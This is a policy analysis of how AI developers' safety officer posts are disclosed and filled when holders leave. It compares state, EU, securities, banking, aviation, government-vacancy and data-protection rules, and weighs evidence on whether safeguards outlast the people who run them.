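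The signatory must keep its framework up to date, add a changelog to each update, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The deadline runs from the company's internal approval, so a slow approval process can delay the notice. If the framework assigns a job to "the chief risk officer", a new person can take that post without any update to the framework.

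A long vacancy might have more effect, because it could prompt an early reassessment of the company's framework. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think something has materially undermined the framework or their compliance with it. The company makes the first decision on whether an empty monitoring post is such a reason.

The AI Office also receives a report on each new model that must describe how the company decided to proceed. The office could use that report to ask who made the decision. The public may learn much less, since signatories need to publish summaries only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

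| Change | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New holder | No express duty to report | Tell the state office only if the change affects a listed contact | No express duty if the framework assigns the job to a post |
| Vacancy | No express duty to report | No express duty, unless a listed contact has left | No express duty, but it may prompt a reassessment |
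| Merged post | Publish within 30 days if it materially modifies the framework | Same rule as California | Tell the AI Office within five business days of confirming an update, if the allocation changes |

### Federal law has not displaced the state acts

Congress has considered overriding both state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

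Neither proposal appears to have become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the midterm elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state rules to continue but think a federal standard is possible. A federal law could reduce disclosure if it replaced the state acts without including similar requirements. It could also require notice when a safety post changes hands, which the state acts do not.

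### What a stock market listing adds

Investors get faster news when some executives leave. A company listed in the United States must file a public notice, Form 8-K, within four business days of the departure of a director, the president, the chief executive, or the head of finance, accounting or operations. Item 5.02 of the form, which sets out this requirement, also covers "named executive officers", who are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers.

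The rule for appointments is narrower. It covers new directors and people who take one of the specified posts, but not other executives whose pay would make them named executive officers. A company can also delay notice of an officer's appointment until it announces the appointment publicly.

Item 5.02 does not specifically list safety officers. If Kaplan left Anthropic, the company would have to report it under that item only if he were a director or fell into one of the officer categories. If he gave up the RSO post but remained chief science officer, it probably would not have to file anything. It also would not have to report a newly hired RSO who held none of the specified posts. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it does not have to file these notices.

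Most of Alphabet's safety leaders also fall outside the rule. The departure of Lila Ibrahim, Helen King or Shane Legg, who lead Google DeepMind's safety councils, probably would not require a notice. Kent Walker's probably would, because Alphabet has listed him among its named executive officers in past years. He has run global affairs, the division that took in DeepMind's responsibility team.

Item 5.02 is more useful for Anthropic's board. If a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust resigned today, investors would know within four business days and could then track how long the seat stayed empty. The item does not cover the trustees, who are not directors or officers of the company.

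The rule also treats directors and officers differently when they leave in protest. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it and file any letter the director wrote about it. If an officer resigned over a model launch, the company would not have to do either, even if the officer knew much more about the model than a director would.

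Annual filings might include some of what the 8-K leaves out. Companies must list their executive officers and every position each one holds, so if the RSO is an executive officer, the list should include that role. However, the list could be almost a year out of date by the time the next annual filing appears.

Securities fraud law provides weaker protection. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, though a half-truth still can. If Anthropic told investors that a Responsible Scaling Officer approved its risk assessments while the post was empty, it could face a claim, provided the omission was important to investors and the other elements of fraud were present.

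### Outside trackers and ratings

Several outside groups grade AI developers on safety and could be well placed to record who holds each post. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' governance and technical work. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates developers' risk management, including whether they assign responsibility for risks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, compares what companies do to prevent catastrophes.

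None of the three appears to keep a dated list of post holders and vacancies. Their ratings mostly concern a company's policies and practices, so a company can keep its credit for having a safety officer after the officer has left. This makes the ratings a poor way to detect turnover, although the focus is reasonable for a rating because a well-designed post should matter more than who holds it.

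Outside ratings of AI developers are also updated too slowly to track who holds a safety post. The Future of Life Institute has published its index roughly twice a year, most recently in the summer of 2026. Dylan Scandinaro led preparedness at OpenAI for only five to six months, so someone with a similar tenure could arrive and leave between two editions. SaferAI rates written frameworks, so its ratings need not change when only the staff do. AI Lab Watch does not appear to have been updated regularly since 2025, and it also depends on a key person, because one person largely built it.

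A more useful tracker would give the holder of each post, the date they started and the date of the latest confirmation. The last date is the most important because readers could see from it that, for example, Anthropic had not recently confirmed who its RSO was. A volunteer could maintain such a list for a dozen companies in a few hours a month. But it would still depend on companies, employees or reporters to reveal changes, and without them readers could not tell whether the same person still held a post.

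### Objections to publishing more

There are good reasons not to publish everything about these officers. Someone who blocks a popular product, or approves one that later causes harm, may receive threats. Criminals or foreign intelligence services that know who can approve a launch or read an unredacted risk report could target that person with fake messages or blackmail. An officer may also leave for private reasons, such as illness or a family problem.

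These objections apply much more to names and reasons than to the status of a post. A company could publish this notice without identifying anyone:

> Release officer: post filled since March 3. Deputy in place. The officer has no research or product duties.

If the officer left, the company could disclose the vacancy and who was covering it by changing the first sentence to "post vacant since June 10; deputy acting". The description of the officer's duties would also show whether the post was combined with another.

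Journalists could often work out who had left by comparing the date of a status notice with LinkedIn profiles, but they can already do that when a profile changes. Another drawback is that the notice could embarrass a company into filling the post too quickly, though the same pressure would discourage companies from leaving a post empty for ten months.

A post's status alone would not show whether a company had replaced a stubborn expert with a compliant novice. Outsiders need the post holder's name to judge that. The company could give the name confidentially to a regulator, much as New York will collect developers' contact details without publishing them. Financial regulators go further and publish the names of many people in senior posts.

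## How other regulated fields keep oversight posts filled

Finance, aviation, data protection and the US government all have rules for what happens when someone in an important post leaves. People have had time to find the gaps in these rules, most of which are older than the AI developers' frameworks. In Britain, financial regulators list approved senior managers on a public register, so anyone can look up who runs risk management at a bank.

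### A vacancy at a British bank

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and by 2021 it covered most regulated financial firms, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). A bank needs a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager such as a chief risk officer. The application includes a statement of responsibilities setting out what the candidate will personally answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so it can check whether a departure has left a duty unassigned.

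If the chief risk officer resigns without warning, events should run roughly in this order:

1. Somebody whom the regulators have not approved covers the post for up to 12 weeks.
2. Before the 12 weeks end, the bank applies for approval of a candidate, who can do the job while waiting.
3. The regulator decides within three months.
4. The bank takes reasonable steps to give the new officer the information they need. It may ask the outgoing officer for a handover note on unfinished business and known problems.
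5. The new officer's name goes on the public register.

Until April 2026, the bank had to obtain the approval within the 12 weeks, but now it only has to apply within that time. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, explains the change in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). A bank that applies on the last day could now have an unapproved chief risk officer for about 25 weeks. The period would probably be closer to 16 weeks, since the PRA's median decision time had fallen to 28 days by early 2026.

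Several firms asked for 24 to 26 weeks just to submit the application, mainly because recruitment is slow. The PRA refused because firms might start to treat a longer limit as normal and neglect succession planning. It also kept the rule limiting temporary cover to absences that are short or reasonably unforeseen. A firm can use temporary cover when an officer falls ill or leaves abruptly for a competitor, but not when it has known about a retirement for a year.

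People covering a post must now meet the same conduct rules as approved senior managers, although the PRA considers how long they have been in the job. They still cannot take on "prescribed responsibilities", a set of duties that the bank must assign to an approved manager. Some firms thought it unfair to hold temporary staff to the same standard when they could not take on the whole role, but the restriction keeps the most important duties with someone the regulators have vetted.

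Under a similar limit, OpenAI would have had to put forward a successor to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who left the preparedness post in late March 2025, by about mid-June. Six of the eight major releases in the ten-month gap came after that. The rule would not have guaranteed a good successor, and OpenAI says other people were doing the work.

The British system is becoming less strict. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to send the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities, and need to send only the latest version. If a duty passes from one approved manager to another in January and to a third in April, the regulators may never see that the second manager held it.

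In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the PRA proposed a bigger change, which would let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of getting prior approval. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, EconoTimes reports. The law firm TLT lists worries raised in an earlier consultation, including that firms might make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure and that regulators would see less of the turnover in senior posts. The government plans to let regulators insist on prior approval at particular firms, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The necessary legislation, UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), was still in the House of Commons on November 27.

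Prior approval is probably the most valuable part of the British system for an AI developer. Unlike notification, it would stop a chief executive from replacing a stubborn safety officer with a compliant one overnight.

### Acting officials in the US government

The United States has a stricter sanction, at least in law, for leaving a post filled only temporarily. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 covers most executive branch posts that require Senate approval. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2022) explains that only three classes of people may fill such a post temporarily. The departing official's "first assistant" takes over automatically unless the president picks a Senate-approved official from another post or a sufficiently senior employee of the same agency.

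An acting official can normally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. If the president nominates a permanent successor, an acting official may serve while the Senate considers the nomination, and for another 210 days if it fails. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, this extension applies to a first and second nomination but not to a third. Once the permitted time runs out, the post must stay vacant, and only the agency head can carry out the post's exclusive functions.

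Congress's previous vacancies law limited temporary officials to 120 days but carried little penalty for overstaying. In 1998 they held about 20% of the 320 Senate-approved posts in the departments, and most had exceeded the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New Vacancies Act*. Under the 1998 act, if someone carries out a vacant office's exclusive functions without authority, the action has "no force or effect". The statute, as published by GovInfo, also bars anyone, including a proper appointee, from approving the action later.

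The act also partly addresses acting officials who want the permanent job. An acting official generally cannot also be the nominee, unless they had been first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy or the Senate had approved them as first assistant. An established deputy can therefore be nominated while acting, but someone the president brings in from elsewhere has to choose between the two roles. An AI developer could draw a similar distinction so that it doesn't exclude the deputy who knows the most.

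The main weakness of the Vacancies Act's time limit on acting officials is delegation. Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2017) describes the act as covering an office's "nondelegable" functions, and many offices have few of these. Once the limit expires, an agency can drop "acting" from the person's title and have them continue most of the same work under delegated authority.

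Rules on who may fill a vacant post do not always work. William Perry Pendley led the Bureau of Land Management for 424 days under authority delegated by the interior secretary before a lawsuit by Montana's governor stopped him. In *Bullock v. Bureau of Land Management* (2020), a federal judge in the state found that he had served unlawfully, barred him from continuing, and later set aside three land-use plans.

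An AI developer that copied the time limit would have to specify which approvals its safety officer cannot delegate and choose carefully who takes over when the limit expires. Congress exempted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, from the section that voids unauthorised actions and passes exclusive functions to the agency head. Presumably it did not want agency heads investigating their own agencies. A chief executive who filled in for a safety officer would similarly be overseeing their own company.

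### Required posts at American airlines

Part 119 of the federal aviation regulations requires a large airline to have qualified people working full-time as director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or in equivalent posts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a different set of posts if the airline shows it can operate safely with them.

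The airline's manual must set out the duties and authority of each post and list the name and business address of each holder. If one of them leaves, the airline has 10 days to tell its FAA office about the change or vacancy, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). According to an FAA notice, the airline should also state which post is empty and what it is doing to fill it. For example, it can promote an employee who meets the experience requirements or ask the FAA to accept someone with comparable experience.

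The plan may be more useful than the notice. A regulator with such a plan could have asked OpenAI in 2025 how its search for Candela's successor was going. But the airline's notice goes to the FAA, so passengers may be no better informed than OpenAI's users were.

Qualification rules are harder to transfer to AI. At smaller operators whose captains need an airline transport pilot certificate, the director of operations must hold one too. Under eCFR's *§ 119.71 Management personnel*, one way to meet the experience requirement is to have spent three of the last six years as a supervisor or manager in a post with operational control over flights. AI has no equivalent certificate, and experts would disagree about what experience a safety officer needs. A rule that required years of work on dangerous-capability tests would leave very few candidates, most of them at a few competing companies. A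 looser rule could let in people with experience of nuclear or aviation safety, whom David Robinson thought OpenAI lacked.

Even in aviation, the rules are least specific about the safety post. At large airlines, the other four required managers must meet detailed experience requirements, while the director of safety only has to meet a general standard of training, experience and expertise. Part 119 does not require smaller operators to appoint a director of safety. The 10-day deadline does not limit how long a post can stay empty, so the length of a vacancy depends largely on whether the local FAA office presses the airline to fill it.

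### Data protection officers and the X-FAB case

European privacy law does more to protect oversight officers from dismissal than to prevent vacancies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors their compliance. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

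When a data protection officer leaves, an organisation that still needs one under the GDPR must appoint another, publish the new contact details and send them to the data protection authority. The authority does not approve the appointment. The GDPR sets no grace period and has no rules on acting officers, so a company could argue for some time that it was still looking for a replacement.

Article 38 of the GDPR lets a data protection officer have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interest. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this condition in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). The case concerned a German company's employee who was both its data protection officer and the chair of its works council, which represents staff. According to a summary on JD Supra, the company dismissed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority,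 and repeated the dismissal as a precaution when the GDPR came into force in May 2018. He sued to keep the post and won in two German courts.

Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO’s Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) describes the court's two main rulings. First, national law can go further than the GDPR and allow a data protection officer to be dismissed only for just cause, as long as this does not undermine the GDPR's aims, so it cannot keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post. Second, a conflict can exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must apply this test to the facts of each case.

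In June 2023, after a dispute of five and a half years, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two roles conflicted and that the company could dismiss him. A lawsuit that long might compensate a wrongly dismissed AI safety officer, but it would do nothing about the model they had refused to approve.

The conflict test transfers much better because it depends on what the person's other job allows them to decide. For AI, the test would be whether a safety officer also decides which models the company trains and how. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would probably fail this test, as would Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. A general counsel might pass, but would not necessarily be a better judge of the evidence.

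Many companies seem to fall short of this test. The law firm Matheson notes that Irish and multinational businesses regularly give the role to their chief operating or technology officer, who is especially likely to decide how the company uses data. Authorities sometimes act, as in 2022, when Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its officer also managed two firms that processed data on its behalf.

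Data protection officers advise and monitor, but Article 38 of the GDPR does not give them a veto. A company can follow every rule about the officer's independence, including the rule against conflicts of interest, and still ignore the officer's advice.

### Removing a bank's chief risk officer

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, deals more directly with an executive who wants to remove an inconvenient officer. According to BIS's summary of its principles, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a bank's chief risk officer should have enough standing, independence, resources and access to the board to do the job. The full 2015 text adds that the officer should have no responsibility for business lines that earn revenue. In principle, the chief operating officer, finance chief or another senior manager should not also serve as chief risk officer.

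A chief executive who wants to remove the officer should first get approval from the board or its risk committee. The bank should then announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The governance section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires none of these steps to remove the company's own officer.

These steps apply to removals, so an executive may be able to avoid them by making the job so unpleasant that the officer resigns. The principles are also guidance for national supervisors and do not bind banks directly.

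Other regulated fields have less to offer once an oversight post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and it failed in March 2023. The bank was already taking too much interest-rate risk before the vacancy, so the vacancy may have been more a symptom of poor management than a cause of the failure. Still, a heavily supervised bank left this post open for almost as long as OpenAI went without a named head of preparedness.

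### What is lost without a regulator

All of these systems depend on an outside body that can impose a penalty. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to supervise an outsourced computer project properly. The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate, and American courts can void an unauthorised official's decisions. AI developers could adopt many of the same rules voluntarily, but without outside enforcement some rules would become much less effective than others.

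| Rule | Could a developer adopt it alone? | What it would lose without a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A handover note for the successor | Yes | Little, because the successor benefits directly |
| Board approval before dismissal | Yes | Little, if the board is independent of the chief executive |
| Notice of a vacancy, with a plan to fill it | Yes, by publishing it | Nobody could demand a better plan |
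| A test for conflicting duties | Yes | The company would judge its own case |
| A time limit on acting officers | Yes | Management could extend the limit when it became inconvenient |
| Outside approval of a new officer | No | The whole safeguard |

Without a regulator, the rules that work best are those that someone inside the company has both a reason and the power to enforce. A board that must approve a dismissal will notice if the chief executive dismisses someone without asking. No one has the same natural interest in ending an acting appointment on day 210, especially if the acting officer is popular and launches are going well.

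California's SB 53 can supply part of the missing enforcement. A large developer that wrote a time limit into its framework under the law would risk a penalty for breaking the limit, at least until it amended the framework.

It is less clear that a new AI regulator could copy the British approval process. The Prudential Regulation Authority judges applicants for the same jobs at many similar firms, and it can compare a proposed chief risk officer with hundreds of others. An AI regulator would see perhaps a dozen comparable posts, and the people best able to judge the candidates might be their colleagues or competitors. The regulator could still check simpler things, such as whether a candidate also runs research or has a financial interest in the next launch.

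The time limits would also need to be much shorter. At OpenAI's pace during its own vacancy, a company would make about two major releases in 12 weeks and five or six in the 210 days that the US government allows. Dylan Scandinaro was OpenAI's head of preparedness for less than 210 days.

Voiding decisions would not work well for AI developers either. A court can set aside a land-use plan and have the agency start again. An AI developer could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but this would not undo any harm already done, and the developer could not recall a downloadable model like gpt-oss.

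## Evidence on whether safeguards outlast the people who run them

Banks and airlines have rules for replacing oversight officers, but a company can follow such rules and still end up with an officer who does not restrain anyone. Researchers have measured what happens when important people leave laboratories, software projects and government agencies, but there is much less evidence from AI developers.

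### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare the same safeguard before and after the officer who runs it is replaced. It would measure whether the safeguard still affects decisions, such as by tracking the share of launches that the officer delays. Counting signatures would not work, because an officer who approves everything signs just as often as one who delays some launches. The test would also need a comparison, ideally a similar company that kept its officer over the same period.

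Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of an event, such as replacing an officer, from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose an officer delayed 30% of launches and the successor delays 10%. Over the same period, the rate at a second company, which kept its officer, fell from 30% to 15%, perhaps because developers everywhere had learned to fix problems earlier. The first company's rate would then probably have fallen by 15 points even with the same officer, so the change of officer would explain only 5 points of the 20-point drop.

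AI developers make too few launches for this to work well, even if they published everything. A researcher would need about 60 launches under each officer to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. At OpenAI's pace during its 2025 vacancy, that would take more than six years per officer.

The effect of replacing a safety officer is hard to isolate because too much else changes in the meantime. If objections become rarer under a new officer, the officer may be timid, but the company may also have hired more safety staff, or a competitor's release may have made its leaders less patient. Policy rewrites are the worst problem because they change the safeguard itself, which leaves nothing constant to compare.

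### Anthropic's handover and its first-year review

Anthropic's change of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 has all of these problems. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan as the new officer, and it also introduced a rewritten policy and reported on the company's first review of its own compliance.

The review covered Sam McCandlish's year as Responsible Scaling Officer and found the four lapses that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, including a three-day delay in testing and incomplete attempts to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic defended the delay, saying that staff had used the time to improve the tests. It had already disclosed the incomplete attempts in an internal report, and it started tracking such gaps systematically. The company concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. The second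 conclusion suggests that compliance had depended partly on individuals remembering what the policy required.

The review is an unusually frank baseline, but as of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of policy updates had no similar list of lapses for any later year to compare it with. There may have been fewer lapses under Kaplan, or the company may have stopped publishing this kind of self-criticism. The review also mostly covered whether procedures were followed, and it did not describe any launch that McCandlish had delayed or refused.

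Anthropic also widened the exception to the policy's main promise at the handover. It still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Comparing the periods before and after the handover would therefore mean comparing two policies as well as two officers.

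A larger change came in February 2026, when Kaplan was probably still the officer. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. It also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

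Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added Risk Reports. Still, Anthropic dropped the policy's strongest promise without any known change of officer, so keeping the same person in the post was not enough to preserve it.

### The AI cases compared

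The table includes the February 2026 rewrite because it shows what can change while the holder apparently stays the same.

| Case | What stayed in the text | What people still did | What stopped | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO changes, October 2024 | The post, with more duties | Tested models and published policy updates | Tests every three months, which became every six | Whether either officer ever refused a launch |
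| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | The RSO, the anonymous reporting channel and existing protections | Assessed risks, now in regular Risk Reports | The implied promise to pause | Whether Anthropic would have kept that promise |
| OpenAI has no named head of preparedness, 2025 | Review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Reviewed gpt-oss before its release | One person's responsibility for the evidence as a whole | Whether a head would have changed any of the eight major releases |
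| The SAG's last known chair leaves OpenAI, July 2026 | The group and its chair's powers | Rated Astra as Critical and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Public knowledge of who leads the group | Whether the group influenced either decision |
| Google DeepMind changes its leader, August 2026 | The councils' powers | Kept the same known council leaders, as far as anyone has reported | The risk assessment team's place inside DeepMind | Whether reviews are as thorough as before |
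| The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resign, May 2024 | Nothing, since the pledge of computing power was never in the framework | Continued some of the research in other teams | The team itself | Whether the departures ended the team or it was already failing |

Posts and committees written into a company's safety framework mostly survived handovers, while a team backed only by a public pledge did not. Survival alone doesn't show that a safeguard works, and nobody outside these companies can tell whether an officer's objection changed a decision before or after a handover.

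The selection of cases is also skewed, because journalists write about angry resignations and disbanded teams. A smooth succession that preserved a strong safeguard might never become public, and neither might the quiet weakening of one, so it is hard to tell whether the table understates or overstates how well safeguards last.

### Losing scientists and programmers

Safety officers sometimes leave because their safeguard is already failing, so the departure may not be the cause of a later decline. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided a similar problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying scientists who died suddenly. Of 10,349 elite life scientists, 248 had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The researchers excluded 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated, which left 112.

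The researchers next followed the scientists' coauthors, using 5,267 pairs of a star scientist and a collaborator. They matched each coauthor whose star collaborator had died with a similar scientist whose own famous collaborator was still alive. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, but no steeper for coauthors of stars with good connections to government funders. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a patron. An AI developer could similarly lose an officer's sense of which test results to distrust, even if the successor has the same formal powers.

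The size of the effect does not carry over to safety officers, though. Scientists are employed to produce research, so a drop in their output is easy to see. When a safety officer who often objects leaves, the company may release more models, increasing its output even as the safeguard weakens.

Losing a dominant person can also make room for outsiders' work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field while outsiders published more. In the working paper version, which covers 452 deaths, outsiders' articles increased by 8.6% on average and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A respected safety officer might likewise unintentionally discourage challenges to a favourite test, and a successor could reconsider it.

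Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, offers a more direct measure of key-person dependence. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers whose loss would put it in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by finding the smallest group of developers who were the main contributors to at least half of a project's files. That group was a single developer in 57% of projects and two developers in another 25%.

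In 315 projects, or 16% of the sample, all the key developers left at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new key developer took over. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one did, so most of them depended on a single newcomer as they had on the original developers.

The true survival rate is probably lower, because Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. If a lead developer left and all work stopped that day, the project would not count as having lost anyone. But some departures are temporary. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. A safety officer who joins a competitor is presumably less likely to return.

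Avelino and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken over abandoned projects. They did so mainly because they used the software themselves, and one of their main obstacles was getting permission to change the code. A safety role defined in writing should remove that obstacle, because the successor gets the authority along with the job. The motive is harder to reproduce, because hardly anyone at an AI developer will be inconvenienced if safety objections stop, in the way that users are when their software stops working.

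### Vacant posts and new leaders in government

Political scientists distinguish how often a post changes hands from how long it lacks a permanent holder. During Donald Trump's first term, four people led the Department of Veterans Affairs, but it lacked a confirmed secretary for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had a single leader, who served only in an acting capacity.

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) examined whether vacancies and leadership changes were related to agency performance, using a 2020 survey of senior federal officials. The survey received 1,485 completed responses, a response rate of 9.1%, and the analysis covered up to 76 agencies. Officials rated how well their own agency carried out its mission, from 1 to 5. Ratings were 0.07 to 0.13 points lower for each year an agency lacked a Senate-confirmed head. Agencies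 that lacked one for the full three and a half years scored up to about one standard deviation lower than those with steady leadership. The number of leadership changes had no clear effect.

This is encouraging for posts that change hands quickly, but the survey covers a single point in time, and presidents may neglect agencies that already work badly. Piper and Lewis found no clear sign that agencies with less skilled staff under the previous president went on to have longer vacancies. They also calculated that the result would no longer be statistically significant if a hidden factor explained a little over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and ratings.

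Officials may also overrate their own agencies. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) therefore used ratings by executives elsewhere in government, most of whom were in regular contact with the agency they rated. The link between vacancies and performance ratings held across 125 agencies. Agencies with more leadership changes scored slightly higher when the length of the vacancy was held constant.

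The damage also seems to come early in a vacancy. For agencies that a political appointee leads directly, the published estimates imply that ratings fall by about 0.37 points in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third, on a scale about three and a half points wide. Richardson and colleagues suggest that staff and outside groups may eventually treat a long-serving acting head as permanent. If AI developers are similar, a ten-month gap like OpenAI's falls within the most harmful period.

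Both studies cover agencies that mainly deliver services or carry out policy. Some of the suggested causes, such as acting heads' short time horizons, would also apply to a safety post. But an agency can be rated highly for carrying out its mission even if nobody inside it raises objections.

### Watchdogs and risk officers

Inspectors general are a closer match for AI safety officers, because their job is to find fault with the agency they work in. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) reports that 53 of 64 inspector general offices lacked a permanent head at some point between fiscal years 2007 and 2016. The total time each of those offices went without one ranged from about two weeks to six years.

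GAO surveyed nine acting inspectors general and a random sample of staff who had worked under one. Both groups said having an acting head generally did not affect the office's ability to do its job, according to Government Executive's *Acting Inspectors General Can Get More Done Than You Might Think* (2018). This evidence is useful but limited, because acting heads have an obvious reason to say they coped.

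Critics worry more about independence than about the amount of work. Danielle Brian, director of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told a Senate committee it was "no coincidence" that so many long-serving acting inspectors general had faced public doubts about their independence (Brian, in *Testimony of Danielle Brian*). She thought the problem was worst when an acting inspector general openly wanted the permanent job.

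POGO's *Watching the Watchdogs* describes Mary Kendall, who had run the Interior Department's watchdog office on a temporary basis since 2009 and said she was interested in the permanent post. At the interior secretary's direction, she also served on a board that her office was supposed to oversee. Republican congressional staff called her approach "accommodating and cooperative" in a report and warned that it could weaken the office's deterrent effect. They were investigating a Democratic administration, so they had partisan reasons to be harsh. If they were right, an office can keep producing investigations while its head becomes easier on the agency, and a count of its reports would not reveal the change.

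Banks provide the best numerical evidence on whether formal oversight restrains people. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. Banks that scored higher in 2006 had lower downside risk during the financial crisis. From 2000 to 2008, higher scores also went with lower risk after controlling for lasting differences between banks.

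The link Ellul and Yerramilli found between stronger risk functions and lower risk-taking at banks is directly relevant to a role whose task is to object. But leaders who become more cautious may both strengthen the risk function and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this, though no statistical control can fully capture what executives want. They also measured the strength of the function, not what happened when the chief risk officer left.

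American Banker's *Banks seek new blood to fill evolving CRO role* reports that chief risk officers' average tenure at the 50 largest US bank holding companies fell from 4.1 years in 2017 to 3.54 years in 2018. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times* reports that in 2015, 35% of companies had hired a new chief compliance officer within the previous three years. Neither figure shows whether the companies took more risks after changing officers, and studies of that question seem scarce.

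Researchers could probably study whether banks' safeguards outlast their chief risk officers. If these officers stay for about three and a half years, 50 banks would have around 14 changes a year, and the banks without a change would serve as the comparison. Researchers could limit the study to departures caused by death or sudden illness, which would exclude officers who left because nobody was listening to them.

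### Posts, procedure or leaders

If an oversight post preserves a safeguard when its holder leaves, the new officer should stop about as many dangerous launches as the last one did. If the post preserves only the procedure, officers should still file reports and sign forms, but their objections should no longer have an effect. If both the safeguard and the procedure depend on what leaders want, the safeguard should become stricter or looser when leaders change their minds, whoever the officer is.

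The bank study suggests that a strong oversight function can restrain an organisation, and the lack of harm from turnover at federal agencies suggests that replacing a leader promptly need not do much damage. Together they give some support to the view that posts preserve safeguards when the people in them leave, though nobody has yet shown both to be true of the same post.

The criticisms of acting inspectors general fit the view that only procedure survives when people leave. Brasseur (2023) describes a finding by American securities regulators that also fits this view. Some newly registered investment advisers had given their compliance officers too few resources, and sometimes other duties as well, which left them too little time to do the work. The public record of reviews and launches at AI developers doesn't show whether this view or the more hopeful one is correct.

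Leaders' preferences seem to explain the AI cases best. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. The company became more cautious after weakening its written safeguard, with no known change of officer.

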